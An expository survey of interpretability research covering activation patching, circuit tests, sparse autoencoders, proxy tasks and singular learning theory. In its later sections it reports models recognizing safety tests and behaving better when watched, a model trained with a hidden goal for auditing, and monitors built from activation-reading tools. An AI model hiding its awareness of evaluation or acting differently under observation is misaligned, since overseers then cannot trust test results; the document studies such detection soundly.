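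In GPT-2 small, zero ablation tests which components the model needs to output the right name, including those that make it output a name at all. Mean ablation tests only which components pick the right name, given that the model will output one. Bridgman held that each measuring procedure defines its own concept, and that is partly right here because the two procedures isolate different tasks. But some differences between procedures, such as the number of sentences in an average, have nothing to do with what anyone means by picking a name. Unless a researcher has a reason to choose one method before seeing the scores, a high score may reflect the method as much as the circuit.

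### When a patch creates its own pathway

Even a patch that changes the output exactly as a theory predicts can mislead. Researchers suspect that models often store a piece of information as a pattern across many neurons. A component's activations are a list of numbers, so researchers can treat them as a point in a space with many dimensions, and the pattern as a direction in that space. In subspace patching, they change the activations only along a chosen direction. If the output changes as expected, they may conclude that the direction represents the information the model uses.

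Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this conclusion can fail in a tiny network. It takes a number x, computes three hidden numbers, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The output comes entirely from h₃. The value of h₁ changes with the input but has no effect. The value of h₂ would have an effect, but it is always zero.

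Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches in values from a run where the input was 5. Patching h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But patching along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally also changes it to 5. This patch raises h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each. The hidden numbers become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has used the variation in h₁ to switch on h₂, which has no effect when the network runs normally.

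Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They searched automatically for a direction that would make the model behave as if the two names had been swapped. They searched in the eighth layer's feed-forward block, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and in the model's main channel, to which every layer adds its output. For each patch, they measured how far the model's preference for the correct name fell. A fall of more than 100% meant that the preference reversed on average. They then removed the part of each direction that cannot affect anything later in the model and patched along the rest.

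| What the researchers patched | Fall in preference | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the main channel | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the entire feed-forward block slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, while patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared without the part of the direction that does not affect the block's output, as would happen with a dormant pathway. The direction in the main channel kept most of its effect under the same test, so Makelov and colleagues do not reject subspace patching altogether. Feed-forward blocks have many internal dimensions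 where this problem can arise. The one they studied has 3,072 neurons but only 768 output dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions inside it have no effect on the rest of the model.

Some of the researchers who developed the search method objected. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) regard such results as facts about how networks spread information across neurons, and think it is wrong to call them illusions. They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. In the tiny network, the direction of h₃ alone has a part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), that has no effect on the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Wu and colleagues calculated that patching along the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, although h₃ is plainly the number the network uses.

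That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, changes the output to 5. But the remainder of the supposedly illusory direction then also gives 5, so the test does not distinguish the two directions in this tiny network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial here, since a different choice of axes would swap the two directions' roles. They think it is real in GPT-2 small, where such a change of axes would have to mix numbers from different components.

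Wu and colleagues also consider the 46.7% figure misleading. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch reduces it to 0.5025, the preference has fallen by about half, but the model still predicts the same name. They read the 4.2% of flipped predictions as a failure to find anything in the feed-forward block. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to the same task in this model, so a component matters if patching it removes half the preference, even if patching it alone seldom flips a prediction.

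The two groups largely agree about the data. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patches in the feed-forward block flipped about 4% of predictions and patches in the main channel flipped about 70%. The groups disagree about what to call the effect in the feed-forward block, but neither description would justify saying that this block normally supplies the information the model uses to choose a name. An automatic search looks for a direction that produces the desired output, so finding one is weak evidence unless researchers also check whether the model uses that direction when they don't intervene.

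Wu and colleagues' own experiments also complicate the account of the circuit. Wang and colleagues had singled out two inhibition heads in the eighth layer. Leaving out either one did the most damage, as the circuit implies, but patching both together produced the expected answer less than 20% of the time. The information about the order of the names seems to be spread over many more heads in that layer.

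### Tests that a circuit can fail

A score of 87% has no obvious pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a circuit into three strict statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs (between 40% and 60%).
- **Independence:** once the circuit is disabled, the performance of what remains should reveal nothing about the full model's performance.
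- **Minimality:** the circuit should have no connection that researchers can remove without a noticeable effect.

They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two came from compiled programs, so the researchers knew the correct circuits. The other four came from trained networks: the name-picking circuit, an "induction" circuit that continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, a "docstring" circuit that predicts the next variable name in a program's documentation, and a "greater-than" circuit that completes phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

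| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Name-picking | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues report in their main results that the docstring circuit passed the test for minimality, but an appendix reports that it failed. Of the trained circuits, the name-picking circuit came closest to equivalence, but it outperformed the full model on only 24% of inputs.

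The equivalence and independence tests put the hypothesis the researchers favour at risk, so more data make the tests harder to pass, as Meehl thought they should. But a poor circuit may pass because the sample is too small, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens. With enough data, nearly every circuit would probably fail the independence test, because the parts of a trained network are unlikely to be exactly independent.

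A circuit that fails may therefore still be a good approximation. Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones and found that the name-picking circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model. Disabling it also did more damage than disabling a random circuit of the same size. These results are strong evidence against the idea that any large part of the model would work as well.

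The scores are much weaker evidence against circuits that resemble the published one. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the name-picking circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

If the published circuit and a trimmed version score equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is about 1, so the score is no reason to prefer either, even if both score far better than a random circuit. The same problem arises in Wang and colleagues' imaginary model with two parallel circuits, where each circuit alone and the two together all score 100%.

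The problem may be general. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Méloux and colleagues, who argue that several different circuits can match the same behaviour equally well, so the behaviour may not determine a unique explanation. Lan and colleagues also describe a dispute about how small networks learn group operations, such as combining two rearrangements of a list. Two peer-reviewed studies reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism. A third found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results impossible to compare directly.

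How much this matters depends on the kind of disagreement. When a model has redundant parts, as GPT-2 small does, two circuits may both be real, in which case the right description includes both. When two circuits imply different algorithms, researchers need an input on which the algorithms give different answers. The sentences that repeat both names are a step towards such a test. On those sentences, the inhibition heads also attended to the second occurrence of the right name, which the analysis of ordinary sentences had not covered. Any of the equally faithful circuits might be enough for changing the model's behaviour on ordinary sentences, but an arbitrary choice among them would not be enough for predicting its behaviour on new ones.

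### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

A patching result supports a causal claim about a circuit only if certain conditions hold, which statisticians call identification assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three for activation patching: the circuit must include all the pathways that matter, the patch must not activate a dormant one, and the score must reflect the property the researchers care about. The backup heads, the tiny network and the changes in Miller and colleagues' scores show how each can fail.

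Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers to see whether their authors stated such assumptions. None of the papers had a section devoted to them, although six discussed them in part. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind it, and another three did so partially. The sample also included papers on sparse autoencoders, whose features raise similar questions. Lin and Liu propose requiring authors to disclose their assumptions.

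They then had two people code 30 papers. Neither coder found a dedicated section on assumptions in any of them, and between 19 and 26 of the papers used a score in place of the assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year. An abstract would be unlikely to mention a section on assumptions even if the paper had one, so finding none in these 30 papers adds very little to finding none in the first ten. The coders also often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it used a score instead. Lin and Liu chose the first ten papers deliberately and had one person code them, and they say the results do not show how common the practice is in the field.

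The audit is also unreliable about some of the papers it covers. Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads and never addressed the possibility of parallel pathways. But the circuit has 26 heads, and Wang and colleagues used parallel circuits as their main example of how a faithful explanation can be incomplete. They also tested their circuit for completeness and reported that it failed the hardest version of the test. Lin and Liu recorded no attempt at falsification for this paper, although Wang and colleagues tested one of the most important identification assumptions without having a section under that heading.

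## Features in neural networks and the scores used to find them

Researchers who have found a circuit know which parts of a network matter for a task, but they may not know what the numbers passing between those parts represent. According to a widely held theory, a network represents each concept as a direction in its activation space, and it uses more of these directions than the space has dimensions. Researchers look for the directions with sparse autoencoders and usually judge the results by how few features an autoencoder needs, how well it reproduces the network's activations, and how easily a person or a language model can describe the features. Each of these scores supports the theory only if one assumes something the score doesn't test.

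### More directions than dimensions

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) divides the theory into two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that many concepts correspond to directions, so that a text about baseball, for example, moves the activations along a "baseball" direction. The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more of these concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

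A two-dimensional space can hold only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three at 120° to each other. Suppose each direction stands for a concept and only one concept is present. If the activation measures 1 along that concept's direction, it measures −0.5 along the other two, so the concept is still identifiable. If two concepts are present, they partly cancel, and the activation measures only 0.5 along each. The arrangement therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together. A space with hundreds of dimensions can hold many more directions with much smaller overlaps.

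The theory would explain why single neurons are often hard to interpret. If concepts lie along overlapping directions, a typical neuron takes part in many concepts, each of which typically involves many neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a famous neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

### What an autoencoder learns to do

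Let x be the list of activations at one point in a network. A sparse autoencoder turns x into a much longer list of feature activations, f(x), most of which are zero. It then rebuilds x by adding up the directions of the active features, each in proportion to its activation. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the quantity that training tries to minimize, leaving aside an extra term that some designs need:

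L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list, so the first term is the reconstruction error. S is a penalty for using many features, and λ sets its weight. Suppose an autoencoder can rebuild an activation with 40 features and an error of 2.0, or with 50 features and an error of 1.5. If the penalty is the number of active features and λ is 0.04, the totals are 3.6 and 3.5, so using 50 features gives the lower total. If λ is 0.06, the totals are 4.4 and 4.5, so using 40 features does.

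Researchers choose both λ and the total number of features in the autoencoder, so an autoencoder with 49,152 features is not evidence that the network has 49,152. The formula also doesn't measure what the network does with x afterwards or whether anyone could understand the features.

| Score | What it measures | Premise that connects it to the network's own features |
|---|---|---|
| Active features per input | How many features the autoencoder uses to rebuild an activation | The network represents each input with few features, and the sparsest way to rebuild an activation is the network's way |
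| Loss recovered | How well the network still predicts text when it has to work with rebuilt activations | Features that add up to nearly the right activation are the ones the network put together |
| Automated rating | How well a language model's description of a feature fits the texts that activate it | The network uses features that people can describe, and a feature that people can describe is one the network uses |

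To calculate the loss recovered, researchers compare the network's error at predicting the next word in three conditions:

loss recovered = (error with ablation − error with rebuilt activations) / (error with ablation − normal error)

Suppose the error is normally 3, rises to 8 when researchers ablate the activations, and is 3.5 when they use the rebuilt activations instead. The rebuilt activations remove 4.5 of the 5 points of error that ablation adds, so the score is 90%. Like faithfulness, the score depends on the kind of ablation. The smallest autoencoder that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small scored 91.5% against zero ablation and 87.6% against mean ablation.

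The loss recovered depends only on what the features add up to. If a network builds an activation from two directions, an autoencoder can rebuild it just as accurately from a single direction that is their sum, and the sparsity penalty favours the single direction. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes with six features. A large autoencoder could instead learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Both lists rebuild every activation perfectly, but a researcher who trusted the scores would choose the incorrect list of nine, because it needs only one active feature per input and the correct list needs two.

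For an automated rating, a language model reads texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. Researchers then test the description, for example by checking whether a model can use it to recognize the feature. But a good description may reflect a pattern in the texts more than anything the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) notes that autoencoders can yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Jørgensen and Hansen regard an autoencoder as a set of probes without known labels. On that view, a well-described feature, like an accurate probe, may detect information that the network never uses.

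### When better scores came with worse features

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a note from March 2024, Olah and Jermyn complained about a pattern in interpretability papers, in which researchers define a metric, claim that it corresponds to some property of interest, and measure it with great care without establishing that it does. They called this a kind of cargo-cult science, the physicist Richard Feynman's term for work that imitates the outward form of science. They did not say how many papers do this, but they gave an example from their own team's work, a change to the sparsity penalty called tanh regularization.

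Researchers would like to penalize the number of active features, but this number changes in jumps and training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. A common substitute is the sum of the feature activations. Training can reduce this sum by shrinking every activation, which makes the reconstruction worse. A tanh penalty instead adds up the hyperbolic tangents of the activations. The hyperbolic tangent rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one. For two features with activations of 0.5 and 5, the sum of activations is 5.5 and the tanh penalty is 0.46 + 1.00 = 1.46, which is closer to the true count of 2.

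The summary statistics looked promising at first. The team discovered that they had misled it only later, when it looked at the features themselves.

The good statistics should have counted as weak evidence from the start. The tanh penalty approximates the number of active features more closely, so it was likely to improve the trade-off between that number and the reconstruction error even if the features were no closer to the network's own. Looking at features can also mislead researchers, as it did when people gave the same pattern in BERT several different meanings. But it was a separate check, and nobody had adjusted the training to do well on it.

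### Autoencoders of different sizes

Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a list of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its features breaks down into others). They trained eight autoencoders of different sizes on the 768-dimensional main channel of GPT-2 small. The table gives the scores for four of them.

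| Features in total | Active per input | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered (mean ablation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 87.6% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 91.5% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 95.8% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 97.0% |

Reconstruction keeps improving with size, so these scores don't single out any size as the right one.

To find out what the extra features do, Leask and colleagues compared each feature in a larger autoencoder with its closest match in a smaller one. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 (43%) had a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smallest. Adding all 657 to the smallest autoencoder reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so they contained information it had missed. One of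 them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smallest autoencoder had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding features that did have a close match usually increased the error, because the autoencoder then counted the same information twice.

The figure of 43% depends on the cutoff. Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 after exploring the data, and 0.4 for another model, Gemma 2 2B. Random variation in training is unlikely to explain the missing features, because 94% of features had a close match when they compared autoencoders of the same size. However, that agreement may not be general. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2026 paper in which Paulo and Belrose report that autoencoders can learn different features from the same data.

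Leask and colleagues also tested whether features are atomic. They took the directions of all 49,152 features in one of the larger autoencoders and trained a second, smaller autoencoder to rebuild each direction from about four of its own 2,304 features. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

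This is good evidence that the directions overlap in meaningful ways, but weaker evidence that "Einstein" is only a combination of simpler features. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. It also had its own sparsity constraint, so its features may not be atomic either. A network might well have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction lies close to the one for scientists.

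The experiments are strong evidence that the standard method does not yield a canonical list of features at any size, although Leask and colleagues studied only two models and no very large autoencoders. The results do not refute the theory that networks represent concepts as directions. That theory predicts that autoencoders will converge on one list only with the added assumption that the sparsest description of an activation is the one the network uses, and the blue-square example is a reason to doubt that assumption before doubting the theory. Leask and colleagues say they don't know whether canonical features exist. They advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task, which is reasonable advice for a practical tool but would be odd for an instrument meant to detect features that are already there.

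### A challenge to superposition

Cammarata disputes the theory itself. He and Chris Olah had found the circuit that researchers first used to illustrate superposition. In an image network called InceptionV1, a car feature appeared to spread across several neurons for dogs. If the network stored "car" in that combination, later neurons should read it back out, but Cammarata now says none do. He also reports that after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret, up from almost none.

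Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job (counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately) and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of neurons in a language model were interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and warns that the new figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job.

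Unlike an autoencoder's features, neurons are undoubtedly parts of the network. But the percentage of neurons that are interpretable, like an automated rating, mainly measures how well people can describe them. The absence of a reader in InceptionV1 tests the theory more directly, because the theory predicted one. This result covers only one circuit in an image network, so language models could still use superposition. If Cammarata is also right about language models, researchers are training autoencoders to undo superposition that isn't there.

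### Comparisons with simpler methods

If autoencoders find the concepts a network uses, their features should be useful for detecting or controlling those concepts. In 2025, several groups compared these features with simpler methods on such tasks.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used features to build probes for 113 tasks, each requiring a yes-or-no answer about a text. They chose conditions in which good features should help most: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. Probes built on features sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual tasks, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve its results. Features also seemed promising for finding faults in datasets, but the researchers later got similar results with simple methods.

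*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared methods of steering, which means changing what a model writes. Each method had to make a model include a given concept, such as baseball, in its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction, and the answer's score was the harmonic mean of the three. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and an answer with a 0 for any of the three scores 0. Simple methods did better than autoencoders, and asking the model in its prompt to include the concept worked best.

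Jørgensen and Hansen replied that the features may have had the wrong labels. *AxBench* had relied on descriptions from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, kept the best matches, and adjusted the steering strength for each. Their features scored close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method, but still below prompting.

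Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison with LoRA is uneven because they used LoRA's published score, which came from other concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, so the new concepts may have been easier for every method. But features nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for the concept itself, which easier concepts alone would not explain. Jørgensen and Hansen also selected the best matches from about 131,000 features, so their result shows that some features steer well but is little evidence of how well a typical feature does.

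Part of their result bears more directly on the theory. Steering worked almost as well when they selected features only by which posts activated them, without checking whether the features affected the output. A direction can respond to baseball without making a model write about baseball, so this is some evidence that the features help produce text. As with patching, though, a successful intervention could depend on a pathway that is otherwise inactive.

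Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported disappointing results in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team had expected a probe built on a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but found this largely false. Features did similarly poorly when used to remove knowledge from a model. Nanda and Engels had also worked on the comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, so the two reports are not independent. But both come from researchers who had put a lot of work into autoencoders and had reason to hope for better results.

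The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) gives a simple reason for some of these failures. An autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly, so its features contain less information about a concept than the original activations do, an instance of the data-processing inequality. This loss puts features at a disadvantage when researchers already know which concept they want and have examples of it. The paper recommends using autoencoders to discover concepts that nobody has thought to look for. The comparisons with baselines hardly test that use, because every task began with a concept the researchers had already chosen.

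### Proxy tasks in place of reconstruction scores

Nanda and colleagues concluded that their team had been using the wrong scores. The team had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, but had learned little about whether the features made networks easier to understand. A reconstruction error of zero would have been excellent, but nobody could say what it meant to reduce the error without eliminating it.

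The team now starts with a goal that would help make future AI safe, which it calls a North Star. It then chooses a "proxy task" to measure progress towards that goal on existing models. A proxy task is suitable only if success at it would convince the researchers that they had got closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first and use complicated ones only if the simple ones fail.

The main example is a safety test of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of cases, but it had become much better at recognizing tests, and the score probably reflected that more than good behaviour. Anthropic's researchers found a direction associated with being tested by comparing the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted this direction from the activations, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. Features from autoencoders worked no better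 than this much simpler method.

Critics of the approach object that success at a task tests whether a method is useful, not whether a theory is true. Prompting won on *AxBench*, and it requires no theory of activations. The Sonnet experiment also doesn't show that the model has a distinct feature for being tested, because the subtracted direction could have mixed several things together and still worked. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that side effects of the intervention are hard to rule out in such experiments. If steering would succeed about as often without discrete features as with them, its success has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

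Nanda and colleagues would accept much of this, since their priority is safety and they say that partial understanding was enough in the Sonnet case. They also argue that a task can test understanding. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. The correct answer is known, and a method that revealed nothing about the model would be unlikely to help anyone find it. Similarly, if one direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing it should make the model comply. Both are real tests, but of much narrower claims than the theory that networks compute with features.

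Failure at a task can also be stronger evidence about a theory than success. DeepMind's team predicted that if features are interpretable units, probes built on them would work better on unfamiliar data. The prediction mostly failed, which makes it less likely that features are interpretable units, although the problem could be the autoencoders or the assumption that interpretable probes are more robust.

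*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also proposes that researchers judge even attempts at complete reverse engineering by how much they help with tasks. The objection is strongest against this proposal. Someone might discover how a network represents concepts but be unable to use the discovery to beat a well-written prompt. By this standard the research would look like a failure, and laboratories might stop funding it. Reconstruction error is no better as a test of such a discovery. Researchers could instead use the discovery to predict what happens inside the network under conditions nobody has tried, then check whether the predictions are correct.

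### Where the research stands

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now focuses on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction.

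A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but Lindsey also has practical reasons for working on different problems. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only their text may miss signs of bad behaviour. Investigators also need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did something harmful. Both practical reasons would apply even if the feature theory were true.

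One of the newer tools turns activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training again rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. A description could therefore score well even if its words don't mean what a reader takes them to mean.

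In addition to using that score, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked findings about Claude Opus 4.6 with independent methods, including cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents using other methods. According to Lindsey, some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its models now use tools that translate activations into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

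## The learning coefficient as a sign that a circuit has formed

Researchers usually look for circuits in finished networks, one task at a time. They could study training more easily if they could automatically calculate, from saved copies of a network, a number that changed when a circuit formed. One candidate is the local learning coefficient. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models with redundant parameters. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, estimates of this coefficient jump at certain moments in training "as a new piece of internal structure forms". The argument that these jumps are signs of circuits forming starts from a theorem that Watanabe proved, but it requires five more steps, and nobody has proved most of them.

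### What the theory proves

The theorem is about a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of a network's parameters and updates these probabilities as it sees more examples. Each region of settings has a "free energy" of approximately

F = nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of examples, L is the loss (the average error per example) at the best setting in the region, and λ is the region's learning coefficient. The region with the lowest free energy receives most of the probability.

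The coefficient λ measures how tightly the data constrain the parameters. Suppose we accept any parameter setting whose loss is within a small tolerance of the minimum. If we halve the tolerance, the volume of acceptable settings shrinks to about (½)^λ of what it was. If the loss is u² + v², both parameters matter separately, so λ is 1 and half the volume remains. If the loss is (u + v)², a change in u can cancel a change in v, so λ is only ½ and about 71% of the volume remains. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2. Neural networks have many redundant parameters, so their λ is often much lower than d/2.

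The learner therefore trades accuracy against λ. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.5 and a λ of 2, and another has a loss of 0.4 and a λ of 10. With 100 examples, their free energies are 59 and 86, so the first region gets nearly all the probability. With 1,000 examples, they are 514 and 469, so nearly all the probability moves to the second region. This abrupt switch, which researchers call a phase transition, happens at about 500 examples. If we ignore the smaller terms in Watanabe's formula, the odds are about 2,800 to 1 in favour of the first region at 400 examples and 6,800 to 1 in favour of the second at 600.

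### Five steps from the theorem to a circuit

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Starting point: a Bayesian learner trades loss against λ | Proved for very large datasets and smooth loss functions |
| 1. Networks trained by gradient descent behave like Bayesian learners | Informal, with a partial proof and tests on toy models |
| 2. The coefficient can describe the surroundings of a single solution | Proved where the loss is at a minimum, informal elsewhere |
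| 3. Random sampling gives a good estimate of the coefficient | Tested on networks whose true coefficient is known |
| 4. A change in the estimate marks a phase transition | Tested on toy models, informal for language models |
| 5. A phase transition is the formation of a circuit | Informal, with tests on a few networks |

Because the gaps at the links of a chain multiply, the proof at the top cannot make up for a weak step further down.

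### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Developers train networks by gradient descent, not Bayesian updating. Gradient descent repeatedly nudges a single set of parameter values in whatever direction lowers the loss. In addition, the theorem describes what happens as the number of examples grows, whereas training curves show changes over the number of training steps.

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of learning in a tiny network that squeezes six features into two dimensions. Each feature becomes an arrow in a plane, and the arrows' tips tend to form a regular polygon. The pentagon has a λ of 7 and a loss of 0.069, and the hexagon has a λ of 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. The free-energy formula predicted that a Bayesian learner would switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples.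 When the researchers sampled from the Bayesian probabilities, the switch occurred between 600 and 700. This numerical prediction could easily have failed, so its success is good evidence that the formula works for Bayesian learning even with modest amounts of data.

Gradient descent also paused at polygons from the same family, and each drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated coefficient. But Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent switch from pentagon to hexagon. They wrote that Bayesian transitions and transitions in training are not necessarily related, since a barrier of high loss may stop gradient descent from crossing between two regions. They hypothesized that every transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two.

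Mathematicians have since proved part of this step. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows that a noisy form of gradient descent, with a small learning rate, is pulled towards more singular regions, where more changes to the parameters leave the loss unchanged. The proof requires the loss to be analytic, a strong kind of smoothness. It does not cover networks built with ReLU, a common function that turns negative numbers into zero and has a kink at zero.

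### Skalse's criticism and Murfet's reply

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse objected to a different use of the theory. Some of its advocates had suggested that it explains why neural networks generalize, meaning that they do well on unseen examples. They argued that Bayesian learners end up in regions with a low λ, that these regions contain simple functions, and that simple functions generalize.

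Skalse denied the middle step. He described a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials of up to degree four, where most of the coefficients are products of several parameters. He argued that this learner would favour a complicated curve over a simpler one that fits the data equally well, because more parameter settings produce the complicated one. The map from parameters to functions determines whether a low λ goes with a simple function, and the theorem holds for almost any such map. He also argued that generalization is mysterious only when data are scarce, while the theorem is about the limit of infinite data.

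Daniel Murfet, one of Chen's co-authors, replied in the comments. He was not sure that the polynomial example worked as first stated, but agreed that someone could build a learner like it. In his view, λ instead measures how hard it is to refine an almost correct setting within a given model. He added that the theory comes close to explaining how models with too many parameters *can* generalize, but is far from explaining why neural networks *do*.

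Murfet thought the theory at least makes the second question more precise. Watanabe proved that the expected error on new examples is roughly L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where L₀ is the lowest achievable loss and ν is another quantity from the theory. Researchers could therefore ask why networks trained on natural data have a low λ and ν. Murfet wrote that applying this to real training requires "some hand-waving in the connection between training steps and number of samples". Skalse accepted nearly all of this, and by the end they disagreed mainly about which research was more promising.

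A researcher can use λ to detect transitions even if a low λ has nothing to do with simplicity, so their exchange matters less for circuits than it might seem to. Both men expected the theory to be more useful for studying transitions than for explaining generalization. Skalse also did not dispute the first step in the table, because he thinks gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling. Another commenter thought people underestimate the difference between the two, and pointed out that networks trained on a simple kind of arithmetic sometimes just memorize the answers.

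### From a theoretical coefficient to an estimate

Watanabe's original coefficient describes a whole space of parameters, but training arrives at one setting, which is seldom the best possible. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined a local version that covers only a small ball around that setting. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that this is the original coefficient computed as if the ball were the entire space. Lau and colleagues also proved that the local coefficient stays the same under any smooth, reversible change in how the parameters are written. But the definition requires a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one.

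Nobody can calculate the local coefficient directly for a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate it. They start from the trained setting w*, make many small random moves nearby, and measure how much worse the loss gets:

estimate = (n / log n) × (average loss nearby − loss at w*)

With a million examples, an average rise of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72. To get this formula, the researchers replaced the ball with a penalty for moving too far from w*, the free energy with an average loss, and exact averages with samples based on small batches of data. They could justify some of these replacements mathematically, but they could not show mathematically how well the sampler works in practice.

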